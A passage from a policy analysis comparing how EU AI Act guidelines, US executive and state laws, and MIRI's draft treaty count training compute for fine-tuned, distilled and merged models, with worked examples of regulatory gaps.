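The number of parameters cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the one-third rule in effect compares amounts of training data. A modifier of a Qwen2.5 model, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, would need to use more than 6 trillion to exceed the threshold. A fixed compute limit would have allowed much less data for a large model than for a small one, and the Commission wants to treat both equally.

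The rule allows more modification of models that were originally trained for longer. A modifier of a small model trained on only 2 trillion tokens would reach the threshold after about 0.7 trillion more, a ninth of the allowance for Qwen2.5. This makes some sense, since 100 billion new tokens probably change a briefly trained model more than a thoroughly trained one. But the argument about size doesn't explain this difference, or why the fraction is a third rather than a quarter or a half.

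Fine-tuning the 32B model distilled from R1 took only 0.07% as much compute as training its base model, so DeepSeek would have needed about 470 times as much to reach one third. By this measure, DeepSeek is not the model's provider, even though the fine-tuning turned an ordinary base model into a strong reasoner. The Commission could still decide the change was significant, because the compute threshold is only an indication. But a company reading the guidelines would reasonably assume it had no new duties.

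At the other extreme, Cursor's figures for Composer 2.5 imply that it used more than five times the compute of its base model, Kimi K2.5. That is well over the one-third threshold, which applies if Cursor offers the model in the EU. Such cases seem to be unusual. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might meet the criterion and that the rule was mainly for the future. Its FAQ, published alongside the guidelines, describes modifiers as becoming providers only in "exceptional circumstances".

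A modifier that becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and carry out the full set of evaluations and safeguards. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

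Some modifiers never hold the model's parameters but send data to the original provider, which fine-tunes the model and lets them use the result. The guidelines suggest that control of the parameters may help decide who has modified the model, so the original provider could remain responsible in these cases.

### When the original's compute is unknown

Modifiers often won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. The Commission's FAQ lists computational resources among the information that providers must document for the authorities, but not among what they must give to companies building on the model. If the modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the limit is instead fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

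The table compares the final rule with the April draft, in which all the limits were fixed. The first column gives the compute of the original model, and the others show how much a modifier can add before it becomes a provider. The draft had a separate limit for the heavier duties that come with systemic risk.

| Original model | Final rule | Final rule, original unknown | Draft, ordinary duties | Draft, systemic-risk duties |
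|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^23 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 9.8 × 10^24 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^24 |
| 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

For an original model far above 10^25 FLOP, the fixed limit is much stricter than the relative limit. If the original took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a modifier who knows this can add 10^26 FLOP, ten times the systemic-risk threshold, without becoming a provider, while one who doesn't is allowed only a fiftieth of the relative limit. This gives modifiers a good reason to find out how much compute the original took, but two companies could make the same change to the same model and have different duties.

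A modifier who doesn't know the original model's training compute can also have a higher limit than one who does. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. If it did so for a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knew that figure could add up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, while one who didn't could add up to 3.3 × 10^24.

The draft guidelines set the limit at a third of the legal threshold, whatever the size of the original model. The final version changed it to a third of the original model's compute, which relaxed the rule considerably for modifiers of large models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, mistakenly describes the draft as also using a third of the original model's compute.

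### Three modifiers in a row

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and publishes it. Three other companies then modify it in turn, each using 30% as much compute as went into the version it received.

| | Compute added | Total afterwards | Share of model received | Share of first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First modifier | 1.5 × 10^24 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| Second modifier | 2.0 × 10^24 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 30% | 39% |
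| Third modifier | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 30% | 51% |

The last model took about 2.2 times (1.3³) as much total compute to train as the first, which puts it above 10^25 FLOP. If "original model" means the one that each modifier received, none of the three modifiers has reached the one-third threshold. Under that reading, no modifier has become a provider, and the first company's model was below the systemic-risk threshold, so no one is clearly required to carry out the evaluations.

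The guidelines don't address successive modifiers. Arguably, the "original model" is still the first company's, because no later version has become legally new. The second modifier would then exceed the one-third threshold, at 39% of the first model's compute. But this reading only partly closes the gap. If each company instead added 30% of the first model's compute, the total would still reach 1.9 times the original without any company exceeding a third, and any number of companies could do this.

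Companies that arranged such a chain would take a risk, because work done on behalf of the original provider counts as the provider's own. Strangers who improved a published model one after another would not face this risk, but a treaty that counted lineage compute would add their contributions together.

### Crossing 10^25 FLOP with someone else's model

Suppose a company takes another firm's model, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The addition is 83% of the original compute, so the company becomes a provider. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but it is less clear whether the company also has the heavier duties that come with systemic risk.

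The April draft required a modifier to add its own compute to the original model's if the original did not pose systemic risk and the modifier knew the original figure or could be expected to know it. If the sum exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the modifier had the heavier duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, explained that without this rule nobody would have assessed the risks, because the original provider had no obligation to do so.

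The corresponding part of the final guidelines deals only with originals that already pose systemic risk. The heavier duties probably still apply to a company in this position. Article 51(2) refers to the cumulative compute used to train the model, and under the annex, that total includes the training behind any existing parameters the developer starts from. By that count, the new provider's model is above the threshold. The company could still argue that the Commission dropped the rule on purpose, and that a modifier's duties concern only its own changes.

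The missing rule matters more when the modification is small. If the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the modifier adds 1.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. But the modifier has added only 17%, so it doesn't become a provider at all. The draft would have covered this model, whereas under the final guidelines it seems to have no provider with systemic-risk duties. This gap can arise when the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because adding a third to 7.5 × 10^24 gives exactly 10^25.

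### The 15% proposal

The one-third rule determines who is responsible for a modified model. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a 15% rule for a different purpose, which is to determine whether the extra compute counts at all. A regulator would ignore fine-tuning compute if it was below 15% of the original training compute and add it to the total if it was above.

They prefer this to a fully cumulative count because fine-tuning is so cheap and common that regulators would struggle to track it all. They also want to exclude the training that makes a model follow human preferences. In both test cases above, the modifications exceed 15% and would count.

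The earlier calculation, that a 2% fall in prediction error takes 14.4% more compute, is based on a scaling law that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with their model Chinchilla. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model's whole loss, its average prediction error, is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is compute. They chose 2% because they estimate the random variation in loss at about 1%, so a 2% fall makes it 95% certain that the model has improved.

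The derivation leaves out part of the law. The Chinchilla formula is

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28,

with N and D as before. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training removes, because text is partly unpredictable. Only the other two terms shrink as compute grows. If the developer divides the extra compute well between parameters and data, they shrink in proportion to C^(−0.15), where the exponent comes from 0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154.

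For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 can shrink. A 2% fall in the total is 0.039, or about 16% of the part that can shrink. The developer would therefore need

0.84^(−1/0.154) ≈ 3.1

times the original compute, not 1.144 times. Adding 15% would lower the total loss by only about 0.3%, which is well within the random variation. Even a third more compute would lower it by only about half a percent, so the scaling law doesn't support the Commission's fraction either.

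A 2% fall in loss would show that the model predicts text better, but not that it can do anything new, because loss averages over every kind of text. A model could improve slightly at everything without gaining a dangerous skill, and specialised training could give it one while hardly changing its average loss. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, and cite a report that one fine-tuning method greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the compute used in pre-training. The models distilled from R1 needed even less. The 15% figure therefore doesn't mark the point at which new abilities appear, though it may still be a convenient allowance for minor changes.

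Pistillo and Villalobos also claim that their rule would bring models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP within the American threshold of 10^26. This doesn't follow, because adding 15% to such a model brings it to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. To reach 10^26, its owner would have to add 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than five times the original compute. If the addition is exactly 15%, the original model must have used at least 10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP to reach the threshold.

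The figure of 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of 10^26, so it may have been calculated from the threshold instead of the original model. The slip affects the argument that the rule is practical, which relies on fewer than ten developers having trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. A regulator can't use that count to work out how many developers it would have to watch, because a smaller model can also reach 10^26 FLOP if someone trains it for long enough.

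### Proposals to measure behaviour instead

The consultation on the draft ran from 22 April to 22 May 2025. One response, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, appears in the German parliament's register of lobbyists. It accepts compute as an imperfect measure for now, arguing that developers must track it anyway and that the amount of data is a worse guide to capability. It also asks for an alternative test based on capabilities. In the final text, the Commission kept compute but promised to look for other criteria that smaller companies could use easily.

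Other critics object to the thresholds themselves. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that one-dimensional compute thresholds depart from the act's original approach, which was to regulate AI systems by their context, regardless of the technology they used. Oxford professor Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, warned in 2024 that a threshold encourages providers to get their models below it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

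The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, commissioned outside studies of both problems, and the European Commission (2025) says this work informed the guidelines. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommend counting all compute that contributes directly to changing a model's parameters, with specific exceptions. They would use the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would review it regularly. They warn that pre-training compute has become a weaker guide to capability, and that frequent updates make it harder to distinguish a new model from a modified one.

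*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing how much a model's behaviour has changed. An evaluator could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. The second method can reveal changes that don't show up in an average score. For example, two models may each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly but have only 40 correct answers in common.

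Such tests are slow and expensive, so the framework also allows estimates based on the amount of compute or data used in the modification. Researchers would first have to measure how well these estimates predict real changes in behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues set no numerical limit because they consider the choice of limit legal and political. They also doubt that a provider will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change its model, which makes it difficult to assess the risks of later modifications in advance.

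A behavioural test would probably have classified the models distilled from R1 as new models. But like any test of a finished model, it would come too late to prevent banned training.

### Designation below the threshold

Under the act, the Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The provider's extra duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision, and the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

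This power could cover a distilled model that performs far better than its compute suggests, or the model at the end of a chain of small modifications. The Commission would still need somebody to hold responsible. For a chain, it would first have to decide that the last modifier had changed the model significantly enough to become a provider, despite adding less than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines allow this because the fraction is only an indication, but the modifier would have had little warning.

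Designation works reasonably well in a market with a single regulator, which can demand information, test models and order providers to withdraw them. A treaty would have to give an international body similar powers over companies in countries that may distrust each other.

### Enforcement so far

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

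CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a later AI Office FAQ that covers modified models, among other subjects. According to CADE, the office had mainly relied on technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August 2026, with formal powers available if discussions fail. Much of this work would happen out of public view, and it isn't clear whether the Commission has yet treated any modifier as a provider under the one-third rule. The Commission's page for the guidelines lists only the July 2025 text. The Commission has said it may change its approach as technology and the market develop, and it can revise the fraction without amending the act.

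## How American laws treat fine-tuned and distilled models

The European guidelines give a company that modifies someone else's model a rough test of whether it has become responsible for the result. American lawmakers have not agreed on such a test. Since 2023, a presidential order and four state bills have addressed the most advanced models, mostly with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but they differ over whether later training counts and who must have done it.

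Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and another company, the modifier, fine-tunes it with 2 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold, though neither company exceeded it alone. At the optimistic rental price Heim and Koessler assumed, the original training would cost about $63 million and the fine-tuning about $14 million.

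### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It didn't mention fine-tuning. The threshold was to apply until the Secretary of Commerce wrote detailed technical conditions, which could have settled how to treat fine-tuned models, but Pistillo and Villalobos noted at the end of 2024 that the secretary had not yet done so. They also knew of no model above the threshold at that time, so the omission probably had little practical effect before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

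The modified model in the example exceeds the limit only if fine-tuning counts as training. Even then, it isn't clear which of the two companies would have had to report.

### SB 1047 and covered model derivatives

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with modified models in much more detail. It covered a model if the training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A model fine-tuned with less than that was only a "covered model derivative", as were unmodified copies and copies combined with other software.

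For derivatives in this class, the original developer remained responsible for what others might do with its model. Before training began, the developer had to plan tests of whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and explain how the tests accounted for later modifications. The bill's requirement to be able to shut models down covered only derivatives that the developer controlled.

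In an earlier draft, a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original compute, according to thezvi's newsletter post *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, that limit was 3 × 10^25, the same as the final figure. For one trained with 10^27, it was 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the final figure. California moved from a relative limit to a fixed one, and the European Commission later did the reverse. The fixed limit makes people who modify very large models responsible much sooner, even when they have changed the model only slightly.

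The final wording left a gap because a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, someone who spent $5,000 training a covered model to ignore its safeguards had made neither a covered model nor a derivative. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, only fine-tuning between about 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have produced a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the bill lists removing safeguards among the modifications that developers had to plan for.

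More important for the example, a model counted as a derivative only if it came from a covered model. The bill also defined fine-tuning as adjusting the parameters of a covered model or its derivative. The original model, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, was not covered, so its copies were not derivatives and the modifier's work was not "fine-tuning" in the bill's sense. Pistillo and Villalobos draw the same conclusion about a starting model of 10^25 FLOP. California could have argued that the finished model was itself "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, counting both companies' work. But the total cost was about $77 million, so the model still would not have met the $100 million cost threshold.

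That test would have mattered more every year. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and if the price halves it buys 2.9 × 10^26. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation. The effective threshold would therefore have gone up as computing got cheaper, while better methods got more capability out of each operation.

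SB 1047 didn't name distillation, and a student model is not a copy of its teacher, so the student couldn't be a derivative. The bill's definitions fit merging better. Averaging two models isn't fine-tuning, because it exposes neither to new data, but it is a "post-training modification". A merge that included a covered model would probably have been a derivative, while a merge of several models just below the threshold would not have been.

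A draft from May 2024, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, might have covered some of these models. It applied to any model trained with enough compute that one could expect it to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The threshold would have adjusted as training methods improved, but developers would have had to predict their models' benchmark scores to know whether the law applied. The legislature dropped this provision. When Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he questioned whether regulation should be based on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks.

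### SB 53 and the model without a developer

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that still uses a compute threshold. It requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policies). It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count must include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

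This settles what the executive order left open. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the count of training operations as cumulative, so a company can't avoid it by training its own model in stages. Every later operation counts if it belongs to a material modification, because the law has no one-third rule or 15% allowance.

The duties, however, fall on frontier developers. A company counts as one only if it has trained a frontier model and has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. In the example, the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train and seems to be a frontier model. But the original developer used 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the modifier used 2 × 10^25, so neither is a frontier developer, and California's law would not require anyone to publish anything about the model.

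The state's lawyers could dispute this. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the rule for counting a model's compute, and that rule includes "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out. On that reading, the original developer's compute counts toward the modifier's total. But the definition also requires that "the person has used" the compute, and it would be strange to say that the modifier had used compute from a run another company carried out before the modifier was involved.

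SB 53 also does little when the starting model is already covered. Suppose the original took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the modifier again added 2 × 10^25. SB 1047 classed the result as a derivative and required the original developer to plan for it. SB 53 has no category for derivatives. It requires a new transparency report when a frontier developer releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model, but that doesn't apply here because the modifier, who releases the new version, isn't a frontier developer.

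A company that modifies a model can still qualify on its own compute. If it trained a base model further in the proportions Cursor reports for Composer 2.5, its own training would pass 10^26 FLOP once the base model exceeded about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Smaller amounts of compute add up only if they come from one company, and possibly only if they come from one legal entity. The law combines affiliated companies when it measures revenue but has no such provision for compute, so a corporate group could try to stay under the threshold by putting pre-training in one subsidiary and post-training in another.

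SB 53 doesn't name distillation either. A student model is covered only if its own training exceeds the threshold, regardless of its teacher.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to cover distilled models. The New York State Senate's March 2025 copy of the RAISE bill defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model. It set no minimum cost for the distilled model. But the duties applied only to large developers, meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model costing over $5 million and had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total.

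Before the bill passed in June, legislators moved the $5 million figure into the definition of a distilled frontier model, as the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) shows. The change mainly helped the largest companies. Under the March version, a company that had trained a covered teacher model would have needed a safety protocol for every student model it released, even one small enough to run on a phone. The revised definition exempted student models costing less than $5 million.

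At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. R1 was far too small to be a covered teacher, but its six students give an idea of what the $5 million floor would exempt. Distilling the 32B student cost about $4,000. Pre-training probably would not have counted, because the final bill defined a model's compute cost as the cost of its "final training run" only. Even with pre-training included, the total would be about $2.5 million for the 32B student, which Alibaba pre-trained, and about $4.4 million for the 70B student, so all six would have been exempt.

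The definition of distillation was narrow in other ways. It covered supervised learning that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". This excluded students as large as their teacher and students trained by reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge. A student that had learned only its teacher's skill in chemistry might not have been similar enough to qualify. The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, since the teacher itself had to have crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations.

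Above all, the bill put no duties on a small company that distilled a large company's model. Suppose a start-up spent $6 million on a student of a covered model and nothing on other frontier models. The student would count as a frontier model, but the start-up would have no duties until its spending on such models passed $100 million, which would take 17 students at that price. The clause therefore applied mainly to a large developer that kept its teacher private and sold the student, as in Pistillo and Villalobos's "Incognito" example.

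This fits poorly with the clause's apparent purpose. Spoken Goods' *Meet the Politician the AI Industry Is Trying to Stop*, a summary of a podcast with the bill's sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, links the clause to Chinese developers' use of distillation to get around American chip export controls. DeepSeek's official training of V3 came to about $5.6 million at the company's own price. If V3 had been distilled from a covered model, it would just have passed the floor, but DeepSeek would still have had no duties unless it had spent $100 million.

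Open-source groups objected for a different reason. The AI Alliance complained that a developer who published a covered model would have to assess and mitigate every risk from any smaller model distilled from it, which it called impossible. There were some grounds for this in the March version, which required tests of whether a frontier model could help to create "another foundation model" in a dangerous way, since most chatbots are foundation models. The version that passed referred only to another *frontier* model, which excluded distilled models below the floor. The complaint still has some force for distilled models above the floor, because a publisher can't know who will train on its model's answers.

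### How the clause disappeared

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) replaces the whole earlier article with one that copies California's definitions almost word for word and omits the distillation clause. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, therefore adds the compute from a developer's later training to the model's total, as California's does, and judges a student model by its own compute.

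The available accounts explain the substitution but not why this clause was dropped. The National Law Review reported that Hochul wanted a common standard with California and had agreed to replace the computing-cost tests with a revenue test, but it still expected distilled models to be covered. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final law also adopted California's definition of which models are covered. The clause was probably dropped because California had nothing like it. It isn't clear whether anyone in the negotiations argued against it on its merits.

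New York's version improves on California's in one respect, because it defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert. If the two companies in the example had planned the work together, New York could treat them as one developer with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It could do the same with two subsidiaries of one group, but not with unrelated developers who never communicated.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law as substantially modelled on those of California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies annual independent audits as its main addition. The opening definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same terms as California's, so Illinois probably counts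 compute the same way. The audits could matter for derived models because an auditor might check a company's training records, but they apply only to large developers and start in 2028.

The table sets out the results. The last column assumes that the two companies worked independently.

| Text | Does later training count? | Is distillation named? | The example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear | No | Covered only if fine-tuning counts |
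| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Clearly only if the starting model was covered | No | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Yes, but duties depend on the developer's own compute | No | Frontier model, apparently without a frontier developer |
| RAISE as passed | Not mentioned | Yes, for students costing over $5 million | Not covered, because it cost too little |
| RAISE as amended | As in SB 53 | No | As in SB 53 |
| SB 315 | Probably as in SB 53 | Probably not | Probably as in SB 53 |

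Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the three state laws are effectively a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. If so, the standard has the same gap everywhere. It may not last, because the Trump administration wants federal law to override state laws on AI development, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

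### Regulating developers instead of models

All these difficulties come from having to decide which operations belong to which model. A law can avoid the question by regulating the company. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 that rules for advanced AI should apply to the large developers rather than depend on the properties of individual models.

The argument is persuasive for many of the duties in these laws. Protecting unreleased parameters from theft, supervising the company's own use of its models and deciding who can stop a release all concern how a company operates. These duties don't change when training a new version takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^26. A company's size is also much easier to establish than a model's ancestry.

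A rule that applies to developers solves nearly every problem with models derived inside one company. It covers teacher, student, specialized and merged models, and every version of a product that changes daily. For example, if SemiAnalysis is right about GPT-5's base model, GPT-5's total compute may be below 10^26, in which case SB 53 doesn't treat it as a frontier model. A rule for developers would cover it because OpenAI made it.

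The state laws apply a compute threshold and then a revenue test. A frontier developer is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year, and it must then publish a detailed safety framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, companies that reach only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report. Even a large developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models. If it releases a powerful student model trained with 10^25 FLOP, SB 53 encourages but doesn't require it to report serious incidents with that model.

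Revenue is also a questionable measure of size. A new laboratory can spend investors' money on a very large model before it has sold anything, and the $500 million test would exempt it from the heavier duties until the January after its annual revenue first passed that amount. New York's earlier test, $100 million spent on training frontier models, would have applied at once. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the switch to revenue as a narrowing of the law. A revenue test does spare companies that can't afford to comply, which is reasonable when the duties are mostly paperwork.

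Rules for large companies work less well for open models, because they don't cover the hobbyists who fine-tune, merge or distil a published model. SB 1047 would have required the publisher to plan for derivatives in advance. The laws since enacted mostly omit that requirement. In a finding attached to SB 53, California's legislature recognised that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

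By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. LawAI, a legal research group, had urged the state to plan for updates, partly because distillation might make models below the threshold worth covering. The department could propose bringing back New York's clause or adding up the compute of affiliated companies, but the legislature would have to act on the proposal.

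### If the parties are states

A treaty can't copy the revenue test directly because a government laboratory has no sales. New York's definition of a person extends only to nongovernmental organisations, and SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. These limits are sensible for a state law, but a treaty with the same exceptions would leave out military and other government projects, which the other parties are likely to worry about most.

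Exempting small developers would also let a state avoid the treaty by dividing its work among companies that each stayed below the limit. A domestic regulator could investigate whether such companies were working together, but under a treaty, the government that would have to investigate might be the one that arranged the split. It would be better to hold each state responsible for all training under its jurisdiction or control, regardless of who does it or how much they earn.

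That would deal with the example if both companies were in the same country, because its government would be responsible for the whole 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. It wouldn't help if a French company trained the original and a Japanese company modified it, because neither government would find a developer over the limit, just as California finds none now. Adding up all the training in each country wouldn't work either, because the thousands of harmless models trained in any large economy would together exceed a limit meant for one model.

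A treaty can therefore direct inspections at developers, since only a few organisations have enough chips for the largest runs and their records cover everything they make. It still needs a count, such as lineage compute, that stays with the parameters when they cross a border. The treaty would also have to specify which government is responsible for the finished model. The modifier's government is the natural choice because it has authority over the company that pushed the total past the limit, but it would need the earlier figures from the original developer's government.

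## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The most detailed treaty text with a rule for training existing models appears to be a private draft. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and published it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until people know how to do so safely. They think learning how could take decades.

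The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and form its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would update the definitions and coordinate inspections. The authors concede that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. The limits seem to have stayed the same since November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 repeats them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a conference version under the same title in July, and its abstract describes the same framework.

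### What counts as training

The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based methods (the usual step-by-step adjustment) or "other search/learning methods". Its examples include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which settles whether fine-tuning counts as training, a question Executive Order 14110 left open. The draft gives pre-training and post-training their usual meanings, with one addition for models older than the treaty.

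The limits depend on both the size of the run and the model it starts from:

| Size of the run (FLOP) | Pre-training a new model | Training an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No report needed | No report needed |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10^23 to 10^24 | Needs approval | Forbidden |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

To get approval, a developer must hand over its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing before the run starts. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It can also authorise exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for work such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

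Post-training also includes "any training performed on an AI created before this Agreement entered into force". Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are already public, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but the authors think it can stop people from modifying them heavily. Without this rule, a company could download a published model, describe the next stage as more pre-training and add almost 10^24 FLOP.

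The rule also means that inspectors do not have to work out how much compute went into an old model, because the draft's limit for a run on an old model is the same whatever the model's history. Under the European guidelines, a modifier needs the original model's compute figure to know its own limit.

This limit is much stricter than anything in force. Under the EU's one-third rule, a company can use up to 2 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP before it becomes a provider. That is twenty times what the draft allows in one run. Turning DeepSeek-V3's base model into R1 took up to 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, so it might have broken the limit if it was one run. Training at the scale Cursor reports for Composer 2.5 would far exceed it.

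### The rules that support the limits

Inspectors can enforce a limit on training only if they can find the chips. Each state would therefore have 120 days to bring every cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models on them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

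Scher and colleagues chose a size of 16 H100s to fit the training limits. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, these chips take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Scher and colleagues conclude that reaching the prohibited level on unmonitored chips would be impractical. They don't give a time for the post-training limit of 10^23 operations, but by the same arithmetic it would take only 73 days to reach.

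An owner can't escape monitoring by splitting up its chips, because states may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to bring a cluster under the limit. Smaller stocks of chips can remain unmonitored as long as nobody rotates them between sites to defeat monitoring or uses them for prohibited training.

Runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors check the training code against that list. Under the draft, the technical body would also supervise or ban some research. This includes research on training methods that greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need, on distributed training outside monitored facilities, and on methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds".

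Under the draft treaty, AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector therefore doesn't have to prove why a developer exceeded the limits. Other states may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware, so it is important to know exactly which training breaks the limits.

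### Repeated runs

The draft has no rule for adding up successive training runs, and its articles don't name distillation or merging. The following readings of how it would treat these practices are therefore interpretations, and its authors might disagree with some of them.

The draft treaty does prevent the simplest form of splitting. A developer who divides 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training into two equal halves would still break the treaty. If both halves belong to one pre-training run, the run exceeds the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the second half is a separate run, it is post-training and exceeds the limit of 10^23 FLOP.

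A series of smaller training runs is harder to deal with. The draft forbids "any post-training run exceeding" 10^23 FLOP. On a plain reading, this limit applies to each run separately. If a company trained a published model ten times, using 9 × 10^22 FLOP each time, no run would exceed the limit, though the total would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

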